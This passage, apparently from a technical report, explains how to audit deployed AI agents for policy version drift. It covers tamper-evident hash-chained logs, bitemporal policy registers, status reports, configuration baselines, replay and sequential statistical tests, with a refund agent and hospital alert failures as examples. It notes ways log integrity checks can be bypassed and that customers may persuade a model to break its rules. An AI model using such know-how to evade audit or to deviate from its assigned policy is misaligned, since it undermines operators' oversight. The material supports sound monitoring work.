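Incorrect reference data are at least as serious for policy version drift. The algorithm compares a decision with what the register lists as valid, so it cannot detect an error in the register itself. It would have missed the outdated document at the consumer-credit lender for the same reason. Where data-handling components are located matters for privacy law but has no bearing on which policy the agent used.

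Guda and colleagues acknowledge that a full chain of evidence can record an incorrect decision, so a "complete" result doesn't mean that the decision was right, even when all five assumptions hold. For example, the algorithm could return "complete" if the software supplied version 7 but the model still paid at 45 days. The result establishes that the software supplied the policy, but not that the outcome was consistent with it.

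One proposal is a separate audit check that could close much of that gap. It compares the factors behind the recorded decision with those the applied policy requires. Version 7 requires a refusal at 45 days, so a payment would raise an alarm. This check also depends on correct reference data, and it won't detect a fault that happens to produce the outcome the policy requires.

### Keeping the log intact

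An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. If an entry is wrong, staff add a correction and leave the original in place. An auditor can then see both what the system recorded at the time and what staff corrected later.

Sequence numbers reveal some missing entries. If a case contains events 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, event 4 is missing. They can't reveal the loss of the last event, because a series from 1 to 6 looks complete whether or not there was a seventh. Guda and colleagues' algorithm catches the loss of a final decision by checking for one separately. Their system also writes an entry before each tool runs and another when it finishes, so a crash in between leaves a start entry with no matching end entry.

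Open Policy Agent's request counter for each instance is less helpful for detecting lost decisions because it numbers requests rather than log entries and appears only at certain logging levels. A gap might mean a lost decision, an entry the operator chose to discard, or a request that never involved a decision.

To reveal changes to existing entries, a system can link them in a hash chain. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues calculate a digest for each entry from its content and the previous entry's digest:

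$$h_i = \text{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \parallel R_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is entry number $i$, $h_i$ is its digest, and the double bar means the software joins the two pieces of data before computing the digest with SHA256, a standard method. If someone changes "version 6" to "version 7" in entry 40, that entry's digest no longer matches, and correcting the digest breaks the link to entry 41.

A person who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every digest from entry 40 onwards. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore require either a signature or a copy of the latest digest stored where the log's administrators can't change it. For example, the retailer could send the latest digest to an outside archive each midnight. An administrator could still rewrite today's entries without detection, but any change to yesterday's would conflict with the archived digest.

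A hash chain can reveal changes made to a log entry after it was written, but it can't show whether the entry was accurate to begin with. If an instance recorded "version 7" while using version 6, the chain would preserve the error.

### The privacy cost of keeping inputs

To check an old refund, an auditor needs to know when the customer bought the item and when they asked for the money back. The log may also contain names, addresses, payment details and messages about illness or debt. Keeping all of this for every decision creates a second store of personal data, which staff can misuse and attackers can steal.

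Open Policy Agent lets operators remove or replace fields before it uploads a log entry. The entry lists the fields that were removed or replaced, so an auditor can tell that information is missing because of a rule, not a fault. But masking too much removes evidence the auditor needs. For example, without the purchase date or the number of days since purchase, nobody can tell whether a payment complied with version 7.

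Guda and colleagues reduce personal data earlier in the process. Their software extracts the fields that the decision requires and replaces identifying details with tokens before it calls the model. The table that links tokens to people stays inside the lender's systems. When a tool finishes, the log records digests of its input and response instead of their contents. But the agent receives only these fields, so cases that need other information have to go to a person.

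A digest can show that a saved input is genuine, but an auditor can't apply a policy to the digest itself. A digest may also protect personal data less than it seems to. If the retailer records only a digest of the number of days since purchase, anyone can recover the number by computing the digests of 1 to 365 and finding the match. A keyed digest, which can't be computed without a secret key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

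Removing an entry from an append-only log would break its hash chain. The retailer can still delete personal data later if it stores sensitive inputs separately and puts only their keyed digests in the chain, because deleting the inputs doesn't change any log entry.

For most refunds, the retailer could keep the purchase date, request date and condition of the item in readable form for as long as it needs to audit decisions. The rule uses these facts, and they reveal far less about a customer than the whole conversation does. The retailer may also need the customer's message, because it may be the only evidence that the customer persuaded the model to depart from the rule. It could restrict access to the message and delete it once the time for disputing the refund has passed, unless the law requires longer storage. An auditor could then still establish which policy the software supplied and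 whether the payment complied with it, but might be unable to establish why the model made an error.

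## Comparing logged versions with the policy in force

Once every decision record contains a policy version and a digest, an auditor can find most drift by comparing the version the software supplied for each decision with the one the policy register lists as binding. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the same test to an operator's claim that its deployed agent is the one it documented. The identifiers in the agent's run records have to match those in force for the model, its tool descriptions and controls such as an approval step.

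### The comparison, step by step

An auditor can adapt Guda and colleagues' run-time procedure for selecting an approved policy by date, which also searches by workflow and jurisdiction and verifies the digest of the chosen file. At run time, the relevant date is the present. In an audit, it is whichever date governs the case, which for the refund agent is the date of the customer's request. The adapted procedure goes through each decision record as follows:

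1. Read the version, digest, case type, jurisdiction and governing time. If the version or digest is missing, return "unknown".
2. Fetch the approved versions for that case type and jurisdiction from the register.
3. Keep those whose period of validity includes the governing time. If none remains, return "unknown".
4. If the version and digest in the record match a remaining entry, return "current".
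5. Otherwise, look for that version and digest among the other entries for the same case type and jurisdiction. If they aren't there, return "unknown".
6. If that version's validity ended before the governing time, return "stale". If it had yet to begin, return "early".

Suppose the digest of version 7 of the refund policy is b27e. The procedure would classify these five decisions as follows:

| Request made | Version and digest in the record | Version in force | Result |
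|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 6, 8c41 | 6 | Current |
| 15 March | 6, 8c41 | 7 | Stale |
| 26 February | 7, b27e | 6 | Early |
| 15 March | 7, 5d0a | 7 | Unknown |
| 15 March | None | 7 | Unknown |

The fourth row has the right version name but the wrong text, so comparing names alone would have classified that decision as current. Comparing digests alone could also mislead, because it can't distinguish an instance deliberately rolled back to the text of version 6 from one that was never updated from version 6.

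The auditor should separately compare each policy copy in the record, including the system prompt and the retrieved help page, with the policy in force. A decision can rely on a current prompt and an outdated help page, and a single combined result would hide which one needs replacing.

Zhao's rules for testing a claim show why the report should include the unknown decisions without counting them as current. Suppose the retailer claims that its software supplied version 7 for every refund request in March. One authenticated stale record contradicts the claim. To support it, the retailer needs a match for every request and evidence that the log captured them all. If the evidence neither contradicts nor fully supports the claim, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) similarly gives a policy check three possible outcomes: comply,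 violate or undecidable from the record.

### When a rule applied and when the organisation recorded it

Each register entry needs both the period in which the rule applies and the day the organisation recorded it. Engineers call a database that keeps both "bitemporal". *Temporal Patterns* (Fowler, 2005) illustrates the difference with a customer's address. A company may want to know where the customer lived on 1 July 1999, or where it believed, when it sent a bill on 12 August, that the customer had lived on 1 July.

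The two dates differ when an organisation backdates a rule. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, and private contractors process its claims. In *Cardiac Contractility Modulation (CCM) for Heart Failure (HF)* (2026), CMS tells contractors to pay for an implanted heart device when the patient is in an approved study and the treatment took place on or after 28 October 2025. But CMS first issued this instruction on 19 December, then issued a corrected version on 9 March 2026 and gave contractors until 6 April to implement it.

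Suppose a hospital treats an eligible patient on 10 November 2025, and a contractor's system refuses the claim under its previous rule. Suppose also that the contractor records each instruction on the day CMS issues it. Whether the refusal is evidence of drift depends on when the system made it:

| Claim refused on | Rule for 10 November in today's register | Rule for 10 November in the register as it stood that day | Interpretation |
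|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | New | Old | No drift at the time, but the outcome is now wrong |
| 15 January 2026 | New | New | A delay that CMS had allowed for |
| 10 April 2026 | New | New | Drift |

The contractor would see three identical errors if it had only the period of validity. Adding the recording date shows that nobody could have applied the new rule on 1 December. TDWI's *The Bitemporal Problem* (2026) makes the same point about a financial report based on a figure that someone later corrects. To defend the report to an auditor, the organisation has to reconstruct its data as it stood on the day it produced the report.

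When a decision comes out as stale, the auditor therefore needs to repeat the lookup using only the entries that the register held when the system made the decision. If the result changes to "current", the organisation may have to correct the outcome, but it has no outdated system to repair. CMS also treated outcomes separately. It told contractors not to search their files for claims from before the implementation date, but to adjust any that somebody brought to their attention. This saves work, but a wrong refusal stays in place if the hospital never raises it.

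The correction of 9 March added four types of treatment location to the list that contractors accept. A system still using the December text after 6 April would return claims from those locations. Both texts apply from 28 October 2025, so only the recording date shows which is newer.

The effective date may also be wrong. CMS issued the instruction *National Coverage Determination (NCD) Removal* on 20 May 2021 with an effective date of 1 October. On 8 June CMS replaced it and changed the effective date to 1 January of the same year. If a contractor had overwritten the October date, it would have lost the record of why it processed any claims under the old rule in the 19 days between the two instructions.

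Staff must be able to backdate the period of validity, but not the recording date. The database XTDB enforces this by accepting past dates for when a fact was true but not for when it was recorded. If the retailer's staff entered version 7 in the register on 5 March, they could still give it an effective date of 1 March, but the register would show that they entered it four days late.

### Measuring lag and staleness

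The retailer can summarise the comparison in three measures. The first is activation lag. If version 7 takes effect at time $e$ and instance $i$ activates it at time $a_i$, the lag is

$$L_i = a_i - e.$$

A negative value means the instance activated the version too early. If the instance still hasn't activated it, the lag is at least the time since $e$ and keeps growing. The retailer should look at the longest lag as well as the average. If nineteen instances have no lag and one has a lag of three days, the average is only 3.6 hours and the median is zero.

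The other two measures are the share of stale decisions, $S$, and the share with no usable version, $U$. If $N$ is the number of decisions in the period, then

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{stale}}}{N}, \qquad U = \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

The true share of stale decisions lies between $S$ and $S + U$, because anywhere from none to all of the unknown decisions could be stale. If 1% of decisions are known to be stale and another 40% have no usable version, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 41%. Some faults also move decisions from one measure to the other. If the stuck instance had also stopped logging its policy version, $S$ would be zero and all its decisions would count toward $U$.

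### One stale instance for three days

Suppose the retailer's twentieth instance stays on version 6 for the first three days of March. At 500 requests a day, it makes 1,500 stale decisions. All 20 instances together make 30,000 decisions in that time, so 5% are stale. About 30 of the 1,500, or 2%, are discriminating cases, though the number would vary by chance, usually between 20 and 40.

The retailer probably lost money on the 30 cases. It can find them by replaying the 1,500 logged requests through both versions and keeping those with different outcomes. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues describe a similar "decision diff" for testing new rules before they go live. It lists the cases that the change would newly allow, deny or send to a person.

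The retailer still needs the larger number, 1,500. The other 1,470 customers got the right outcome, but some may have heard that refunds end after 60 days and may act on that later. An auditor who asks whether the retailer applied its own policy will also count all 1,500. The number of discriminating cases also depends on which rule changed. An instance that misses version 7 will probably miss version 8 too, and version 8 might affect half of all requests.

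Counting stale decisions also detects the problem sooner. The stuck instance makes a stale decision about every three minutes, but it receives a case that the old and new rules would decide differently only about every two and a half hours. A monitor that compares versions could therefore raise an alarm within minutes of midnight on 1 March, while one that looks for wrong payments might have nothing to find until morning. *Auditable Agents* calls the delay between a violation and its discovery "audit detection latency".

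The larger number alone can make the harm look greater than it is. If version 7 had only corrected a spelling mistake, the same instance would have made 1,500 stale decisions but no wrong payments. An engineer deciding whether to wake a colleague at night needs both figures.

### Status reports from running instances

Decision records reveal drift only after a decision. The retailer can find an outdated instance before its next request by collecting reports on what each instance has loaded. Open Policy Agent's *Status* describes such reports for the rule program's policy bundles. An instance sends one after it downloads and activates a bundle, after either step fails, or when the state of one of its components changes. The report contains the active revision and the times of the last request to the bundle server and the last successful request, download and activation.

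Together, these fields can locate a fault. For the refund agent after 1 March, they might be read like this:

| Status report | Likely state of the instance |
|---|---|
| Active revision 7 | It has loaded version 7 |
| Active revision 6; last request later than last successful request | It can't get an answer from the bundle server |
| Active revision 6; last download later than last activation; error message | It received version 7 but couldn't activate it |
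| Active revision 6; recent successful request, old download, no error | The server is still offering version 6 |

The third row shows why a monitor shouldn't rely on download times. If all 20 instances rejected version 7 because of a wrong signing key, the dashboard would still show 20 recent downloads. A gap of several minutes between download and activation deserves attention, though a short one is normal. In a sample report from Open Policy Agent's *Managing OPA*, the two are about two seconds apart.

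The fourth row is easier to miss because the instance is working properly. Open Policy Agent's *Management APIs* explains that a server can answer a request by confirming that the bundle hasn't changed. If nobody has uploaded version 7, every instance will keep getting that answer and none will report an error. The monitor has to compare the active revision with the policy register, because comparing it with the server would only confirm that both have version 6.

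An instance that has stopped reporting is even harder to check. Styra's *View OPA, SLP, and Datasource Agent Statuses* describes a management product for Open Policy Agent that removes an instance from its display after an hour without a report. This keeps the display free of machines that operators have shut down. But if one of 20 instances lost its connection to the monitoring service while still serving customers, after an hour the display would show 19 healthy instances and no problem.

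The retailer can catch this by checking the reports against a separate list of the instances that should be running. It can also compare the reports with the decision log, since both include each instance's identifier. An instance that appears in the decision log but has sent no recent status report is still making decisions, and its log entries show which revision it is using.

Even a complete set of status reports covers only the rule bundles, not the other copies of the policy. Zhao also warns that a configuration shows only what an agent could do, so finding out what it did requires a record of the run. Status reports are best for finding instances to repair, and decision records are best for counting the decisions those instances affected.

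### Comparing configurations with an approved baseline

Many policy copies have no equivalent of a status report. For these, the retailer can periodically save a snapshot of each system's settings and compare it with an approved baseline. *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends this for agents. It advises keeping system prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions in a versioned store, with a documented reason and sign-off for each change to the live system. Scheduled software then compares snapshots of the development, testing and live environments and raises an alert for any difference that an approved change doesn't explain.

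This comparison can find changes that never went through a normal release. AWS's examples include a guardrail setting changed during an incident and an experimental override that nobody reversed. The comparison can also find small differences that built up over months.

A snapshot shows the settings at a single moment. A daily comparison could have missed Grok's 16 hours on deprecated instructions if the instructions appeared just after one snapshot and disappeared before the next. A saved prompt may also differ from the cached one an application is using.

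The baseline can also be out of date. If nobody replaces version 6 with version 7 in the retailer's baseline, all 20 instances can run the old policy without triggering an alert. The consumer-credit lender had this problem because the latest approved document was the superseded one. Comparing the testing and live environments wouldn't reveal the problem if both contained version 6.

An outdated baseline becomes more dangerous if software automatically reverses unapproved changes, as AWS recommends. Suppose an engineer correctly installs version 7 on one instance but forgets to update the baseline. The software would treat the only up-to-date instance as faulty and restore version 6. To prevent this, the retailer should generate the baseline from the register, including the effective dates, and block any automatic correction that would install an expired version. The register then has to be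 correct, so it matters who maintains it.

### False alarms

Some decisions look stale or early only because the comparison used the wrong time. If an instance's clock is two minutes fast, it can log a correct version 6 decision from 11:59 p.m. on 28 February as if it happened on 1 March. At 500 requests a day, a two-minute error affects less than one decision per instance on average. The auditor can mark decisions within a few minutes of the change for separate review, since real drift will continue after that period.

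Time zones can cause much larger errors. Suppose the retailer is in New York and the register lists "1 March" without a time zone, while the logs use UTC. Midnight in New York is 5 a.m. UTC at that time of year. If the comparison assumes the change took effect at midnight UTC, it will wrongly classify five hours of decisions as stale. If requests arrive evenly, that is about 2,100 decisions, more than the stuck instance made in three days. The register should therefore store an exact time with its zone.

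A wrong date in the register can do more damage than either. CMS's *Changes to the Laboratory National Coverage Determination (NCD) Edit Software* (2025) corrects one effective date from 30 September to 1 October 2025. The same one-day error in the retailer's register would misclassify all 10,000 decisions made that day.

Organisations often install a new version in stages, so that a fault affects only a few instances at first. Instances are therefore expected to report different revisions during the rollout. But if the rollout begins on the effective date, the instances still waiting for the update make stale decisions. If the retailer moved five instances a day to version 7, starting on 1 March, the others would make 15,000 stale decisions before the last group switched on 4 March. About 300 of these would be discriminating cases, ten times as many as from the single stuck instance. A monitor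 that ignored all alerts during a rollout would miss them.

The retailer could instead test version 7 in shadow mode before 1 March. Software runs the new rules on real requests and logs the results, while the old rules still determine the outcome. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest introducing rules this way and activating them after review. With shadow testing, the log will contain version 7 digests from February, which the comparison would classify as early. Each entry therefore needs a field showing whether that version determined the outcome or only ran in the background.

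During a grace period, the organisation accepts decisions made under either version. The register can represent this by giving the two versions overlapping periods of validity, so that decisions made under either one pass the comparison. Guda and colleagues' run-time procedure would not allow both, because it selects only the highest version. A grace period needs an end date, or decisions made under the old version would keep passing the comparison indefinitely.

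Finally, an old version may still be the right one for an old case. TDAN's *Temporal Versioning* describes an insurance system that had to process each claim under the plan in force on the date of service, which could be a year earlier. If the retailer had let earlier purchases keep the old refund window, a comparison based on the request date would flag correct refunds as stale, and an engineer who changed the agent in response would make it refuse refunds the retailer owed. Each register entry should therefore specify the event that determines the version, and the decision record must include that event's date.

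## Inferring the version from decisions when none was logged

If the decision records name no policy version, a comparison with the register returns "unknown" for every one of them. An auditor may still be able to work out which version the agent applied, because different rules leave different patterns of outcomes in the log. The method has four steps:

1. Find the kinds of request on which the two versions require different outcomes.
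2. Select the logged requests of those kinds, which are the discriminating cases.
3. Replay each one under both versions and note what each version requires.
4. Test which version better fits the logged outcomes.

This method measures the runtime policy, regardless of which policy text the software supplied. A refund model that follows version 6 from its weights makes the same payments as one with version 6 in its prompt, so the method can catch a fault that an accurate version log would miss. It can't show which copy of the policy needs repair, but it can narrow the search. If the decisions of all 20 instances fit version 6, the auditor should look first at what the instances share, such as the weights or the help page. If only one instance's decisions do, the fault is more likely to be in its own installation.

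### Comparing two sets of formal rules

Comparing two policy files shows which lines changed, but a changed line can affect requests it doesn't mention. Change-impact analysis computes which requests are affected. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a program that does this for rules about who may see or change data.

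Margrave turns each fact in the rules, such as "the user is a student", into a yes-or-no question and arranges the questions in a decision diagram, which works like a flow chart. Every route ends in one of four results: permit, deny, "not applicable" when no rule covers the request, or "excluded" when the analyst has declared that combination of facts impossible. To compare two versions, Margrave follows both diagrams with the same answers and labels each end point with the pair of results. There are 16 possible pairs, and the versions disagree wherever the two results differ.

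In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its rules on grades. They should be able to assign internal grades but not external ones, which are the faculty's responsibility. A careless revision gives them all the rights of faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the revision newly permits, four of which involve external grades. An administrator could spot the mistake from that list without first writing down what the policy has to guarantee.

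Fisler and colleagues also compared versions of the policy behind a working conference-management website. The policy involved 50 yes-or-no questions, which allow more than a quadrillion combinations of answers. Once Margrave had converted both versions into diagrams, the comparison took 2 milliseconds, because a diagram merges identical branches and skips questions that make no difference.

Margrave handled only part of the rule language it was written for, leaving out complex conditions and most data types. To analyse the refund window with it, the retailer would have to replace the number of days with three bands: up to 30, 31 to 60, and over 60. The analysis would then show that the only change in version 7 is from "pay" to "refuse" in the middle band.

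Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, has a more recent tool for the same job. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains that the tool translates both sets of rules into logical formulas, and a solver then searches for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't. The tool labels the new rules equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. Version 7 of the refund policy would be less permissive than version 6. A revision that tightened one clause and loosened another would be incomparable, and would need some discriminating cases that only the old version allows and some that only the new version allows.

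In AWS's example, the developer of a photo-sharing application splits one long rule into three shorter ones. The new rules look equivalent to the original, but the tool reports that they are less permissive. One of them blocks access to private files, which also stops owners from viewing their own private photos.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes the machine-checked proofs behind the Cedar analyses. If the solver works correctly, a finding of equivalence covers every request that fits the application's declared data format, and a finding of disagreement includes a real example of it. In tests on published sample applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. Cedar also supports dates and durations, so the retailer could write its refund window without bands.

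The solver's example might be a request made 45 days after purchase, but the auditor has to replay the logged requests to find out how many customers make such requests. Replay takes little work for formal rules but covers only requests that have already arrived. If it finds no request that the versions decide differently, the solver's analysis can show whether the versions are equivalent or such a request hasn't come up yet.

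### Comparing rules written in prose

These tools can't compare two refund manuals written in ordinary English. The retailer can instead ask reviewers to label each logged request twice, once under each version. The reviewers shouldn't see the logged outcome, because knowing that the agent paid might influence how they read an unclear clause.

Because discriminating cases are rare, even careful reviewers would make enough mistakes to matter. Suppose a reviewer labels a day's 10,000 requests, of which 200 are discriminating cases. The reviewer recognises 95% of these and wrongly marks 1% of the rest as discriminating. The selection then contains 190 discriminating cases and 98 others, so about a third of it carries no information about the version.

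A second reviewer helps if the two make independent mistakes. Both would then wrongly mark only about one of the 9,800 ordinary requests, and both would correctly mark about 90% of the genuine cases. But unclear wording can mislead both in the same way. If version 7 allows refunds "within 30 days of purchase", both might count from the order date when the retailer counts from the delivery date.

Agreement between annotators can't establish which reading of the rules an organisation intended. In the validation of VeriWeave Govern, a rule-checking system built by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled 150 invented scenarios based on European and Austrian rules, without seeing earlier labels or system outputs. They agreed on all 150, which makes careless labelling unlikely. But their labels differed from the developers' provisional ones in 30 scenarios, and in all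 30 the developers had chosen human review where the annotators allowed the action.

A language model could do the first round of labelling. In the same validation, Gemma 4 31B matched the annotators on 146 of the 150 scenarios. Because that result covers only one model on a small set of constructed cases, the retailer would still need people to check a sample of the labels, including requests the model marked as unaffected. Filtering by purchase date would also save work by removing requests far outside the 31-to-60-day range, provided the manual's other clauses hadn't changed.

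### Replaying old requests

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues distinguish two ways of repeating a decision. Re-execution runs the current software on saved inputs, which tests the software. Historical replay reconstructs the decision under the policy and date that governed the original request. VeriWeave Govern uses the old policy's digest to identify the right text. If the log has no digest, an auditor has to replay each request under both candidate policies, version 6 (digest 8c41) and version 7 (digest b27e).

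Both replays need the date of the original request. If the auditor runs a March request in October and the software counts days up to the present, a purchase that was 45 days old will appear to be about eight months old. Both versions will then refuse it, and the case will no longer distinguish them.

VeriWeave Govern's main test suggests that tying decisions to the right version and time matters. The full system decided 98.9% of 60,000 synthetic cases correctly. Without the component that ties decisions to version and time, accuracy fell to 91.6%, and the system wrongly allowed an action in 6.7% of all cases, compared with none for the full system. The size of the drop partly reflects how many test cases involved a policy change. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also built the test around the same rules of evidence and review that their system enforces.

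For a day's refund requests, VeriWeave Govern's "decision diff" would list about 200 newly refused requests and no newly granted ones. An auditor can use that list to choose which cases to test.

A formal rule always gives the same answer for the same case, so the auditor needs to replay each case only once per version. A language model may pay one customer and refuse another in the same position, so the auditor needs to know how often the model complies with each version as well as what that version requires. The requirements are in the written rule, and the auditor can estimate the compliance rate by running the same model several times with each version.

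Missing inputs can prevent a replay. Styra's management product can load a logged request and evaluate it under the current policy. If an operator has masked a sensitive field, the rules can be written to use a harmless substitute during replay, but only if someone saved it in advance. By default, the product archives decision logs for 14 days and keeps them searchable for three, so an auditor who starts a month after the policy change may find nothing left to replay.

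Partial records can be more misleading than none. Suppose the refund agent saves the purchase date only when it is about to pay. Most refusals will then lack the date, and the auditor will have to exclude them. The remaining cases will be mostly payments, so an up-to-date instance will look outdated. The auditor would detect this problem by comparing how often the date is missing from payments and from refusals.

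### Testing which version fits the outcomes

If the refund agent always followed its rules, one refund at 45 days would rule out version 7. Suppose instead that, in cases where the two versions' rules give different answers, it grants a refund with probability 0.8 under version 6 and 0.3 under version 7. The retailer could estimate the 0.8 from its February log, if it knows version 6 was running then, and the 0.3 from tests in shadow mode.

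A grant is then $0.8/0.3 = 2.67$ times as likely under version 6 as under version 7. A refusal is only $0.2/0.7 = 0.29$ times as likely. If the cases are independent, the auditor can multiply these ratios to combine the evidence. Adding their natural logarithms has the same effect and gives a running score. After $g$ grants and $r$ refusals, the score is

$$S = g\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} + r\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.981g - 1.253r.$$

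A refusal changes the score more than a grant does, because a refusal is less likely under version 6 than a grant is under version 7.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, stops as soon as the score crosses either of two thresholds. Let $\alpha$ be the accepted risk of calling an up-to-date instance stale and $\beta$ the risk of calling a stale one up to date. The test chooses version 6 if

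$$S \geq \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},$$

and version 7 if

$$S \leq \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With both risks at 1%, the thresholds are $\ln 99 = 4.60$ and $-4.60$. Here is how the score might develop for the twentieth instance:

| Discriminating case | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant | 0.98 |
| 2 | Grant | 1.96 |
| 3 | Refusal | 0.71 |
| 4 | Grant | 1.69 |
| 5 | Grant | 2.67 |
| 6 | Grant | 3.65 |
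| 7 | Grant | 4.63 |

The seventh case raises the score above 4.60, so the test identifies version 6. Five grants in a row would have been enough to identify it, and four refusals in a row would have cleared the instance.

To find the average number of cases, we need the average change in the score. For a stale instance, each discriminating case adds

$$0.8(0.981) - 0.2(1.253) = 0.534.$$

The test ends at the upper threshold 99% of the time and at the lower one 1% of the time, so the average final score is about $0.98 \times 4.60 = 4.50$. Dividing 4.50 by 0.534 gives an average of 8.4 cases. This is Wald's approximation, which assumes the score lands exactly on a threshold. The score usually goes slightly past the threshold, which raises the true average to about nine.

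The retailer has 20 instances to test, however. With a 1% risk for each, the chance of falsely accusing at least one of the 19 healthy instances is $1 - 0.99^{19}$, or about 17%. Dividing $\alpha$ by 20 gives 0.0005 and keeps the combined risk at or below about 1%. The upper threshold rises to $\ln(0.99/0.0005) = 7.59$, and the lower one barely moves. The average number of cases for a stale instance becomes

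$$\frac{0.99(7.59) - 0.01(4.60)}{0.534} \approx 14.$$

The twentieth instance receives about ten discriminating cases a day, so the test would identify it after about 1.4 days.

Labelling errors slow the test down. When the sample includes the 98 wrongly marked requests, the grant rates become about 70% under version 6 and 37% under version 7, assuming the agent grants half of those requests under either version. The test then needs about 33 cases on average instead of 14. Since the reviewer also selects more requests each day, this takes about 2.3 days instead of 1.4. The retailer has to estimate both rates from cases that reviewers selected in the same way, or the stated risks of error will be wrong.

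### Pooling the instances hides the fault

Suppose the log doesn't identify instances, so the retailer can only test all 20 together. Nineteen of them grant 30% of discriminating cases and one grants 80%. If they handle equal numbers of requests, the combined rate is

$$\frac{19(0.3) + 0.8}{20} = 0.325.$$

A stale instance that differs from the others by 50 percentage points changes the total by only 2.5. Consider a one-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real change 80% of the time. The number of cases it needs is

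$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7} + 0.842\sqrt{0.325 \times 0.675}}{0.025}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}100.$$

The 20 instances together receive about 200 discriminating cases a day, so this takes about 10.5 days. The separate tests find the stale instance in 1.4 days, with a lower risk of error.

The pooled test also depends on a precise estimate of the normal rate. If the agent grants 32.5% of discriminating cases under version 7, the retailer would see the same total with no stale instance. The separate tests can tolerate an error of that size, because 80% is still far from 32.5%. This is a good reason to log the instance identifier even if the software can't supply the policy version.

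### Silence proves little

An auditor might find no wrong payments because the agent is up to date, or because no customer has made a request that could reveal the difference. If discriminating cases make up a share $q$ of requests, the chance of seeing none in $n$ requests is $(1-q)^n$. For that chance to fall to 5%, the number of requests has to reach

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

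If one request in 10,000 is a discriminating case, $n$ is 29,956, or about 30,000. The 20 instances together receive that many requests in three days, but a single instance takes 60 days. The table applies the same calculation to other shares, for one instance that receives 500 requests a day.

| Share of requests that are discriminating cases | Requests before the chance of seeing none falls to 5% | Days for one instance | Average days to identify a stale instance |
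|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | About 150 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 6 | 28 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 60 | 280 |

The last column uses the average of 14 cases. When the agent is unreliable, one discriminating case is seldom enough to identify the version, so identifying it takes much longer than getting the first such case. If one case in 10,000 is discriminating, there is about an even chance that a 14-day archive would have deleted the first relevant decision before the second arrived.

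Instead of waiting for customers, the retailer could send each instance invented requests on which the two versions disagree, with payments switched off. Martin and Xie (2007), in *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, proposed a way to generate such requests automatically for access rules. This method tests an instance with whatever policy it already has, whereas the flip test checks whether a model follows whichever policy it is given. It shows how the instance behaves now, so it can't establish which version governed last month's decisions.

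### The jump that should appear on the effective date

If an organisation can't identify cases that the old and new rules would decide differently, perhaps because its log contains only outcomes, it can still monitor the overall rate of each outcome. A policy change should often make these rates jump when it takes effect. If they don't, the system may still be using the old rules.

Suppose the retailer normally grants 6,000 of its 10,000 daily refund requests. Version 7 reduces the grant rate from 0.8 to 0.3 for about 200 of the daily requests, so the total granted should drop by 100 a day from 1 March. Random variation gives the daily total a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} = 49$. If no instance has activated version 7, the absence of this drop should be noticeable within a few days.

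A single stale instance is much harder to find this way. An updated instance's total should drop from 300 refunds a day to 295, but the daily total for one instance has a standard deviation of about 11. At the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection, it would take about 30 days to detect that the drop had not happened. The other 490 or so daily requests add noise but no evidence about which version is running.

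The retailer can work out the expected jump by replaying February's requests under version 7. Writing the figure down before 1 March stops people from explaining away a missing jump afterwards. The jump can be large. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* reports that a redesigned advisory for hospital staff appeared 850,535 times in the 19 weeks after the change, up from 257,446 in the 19 weeks before. If the count had stayed level after staff switched on the redesign, they would have had good reason to check whether it had taken effect.

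The jump can also mislead. Customers who hear that the window is about to shorten may rush to ask for refunds in February, which leaves fewer requests between 31 and 60 days old in March. Total refunds would then drop even if every instance still used version 6. Checking the grant rate within that range avoids this mistake, which is another reason to log the purchase date.

### Faulty alerts found in hospital logs

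Hospital researchers used decision counts to find broken rules well before language-model agents existed. Many electronic record systems use ordinary written rules to alert doctors when, for example, a patient is due for a test.

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. For each alert, they fitted a statistical model to its normal periods, adjusting for long-term growth and weekends. They then compared the number of alerts the model predicted for the fault period with the number logged.

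| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone | Rule used an old code for the drug | Over three years | 9,774 missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 missing |
| All alerts in the system | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | Fault in an outside drug database | 19 days | 69,592 extra |

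These are numbers of alerts, and the number of affected patients was probably much smaller, since one patient's record can trigger the same alert several times.

The thyroid alert is the closest match to policy version drift. In November 2009 the record system's code for amiodarone, a heart drug, changed from 40 to 7099, but the alert's rule still checked for 40. The number of alerts did not visibly change for the first year, because patients already taking the drug kept the old code and the alert applied only after a year of treatment. The number then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. The alert still appeared 23,519 times during the fault, about 71% of the expected number. In February 2013 one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the alert on test patients, and it did not appear.

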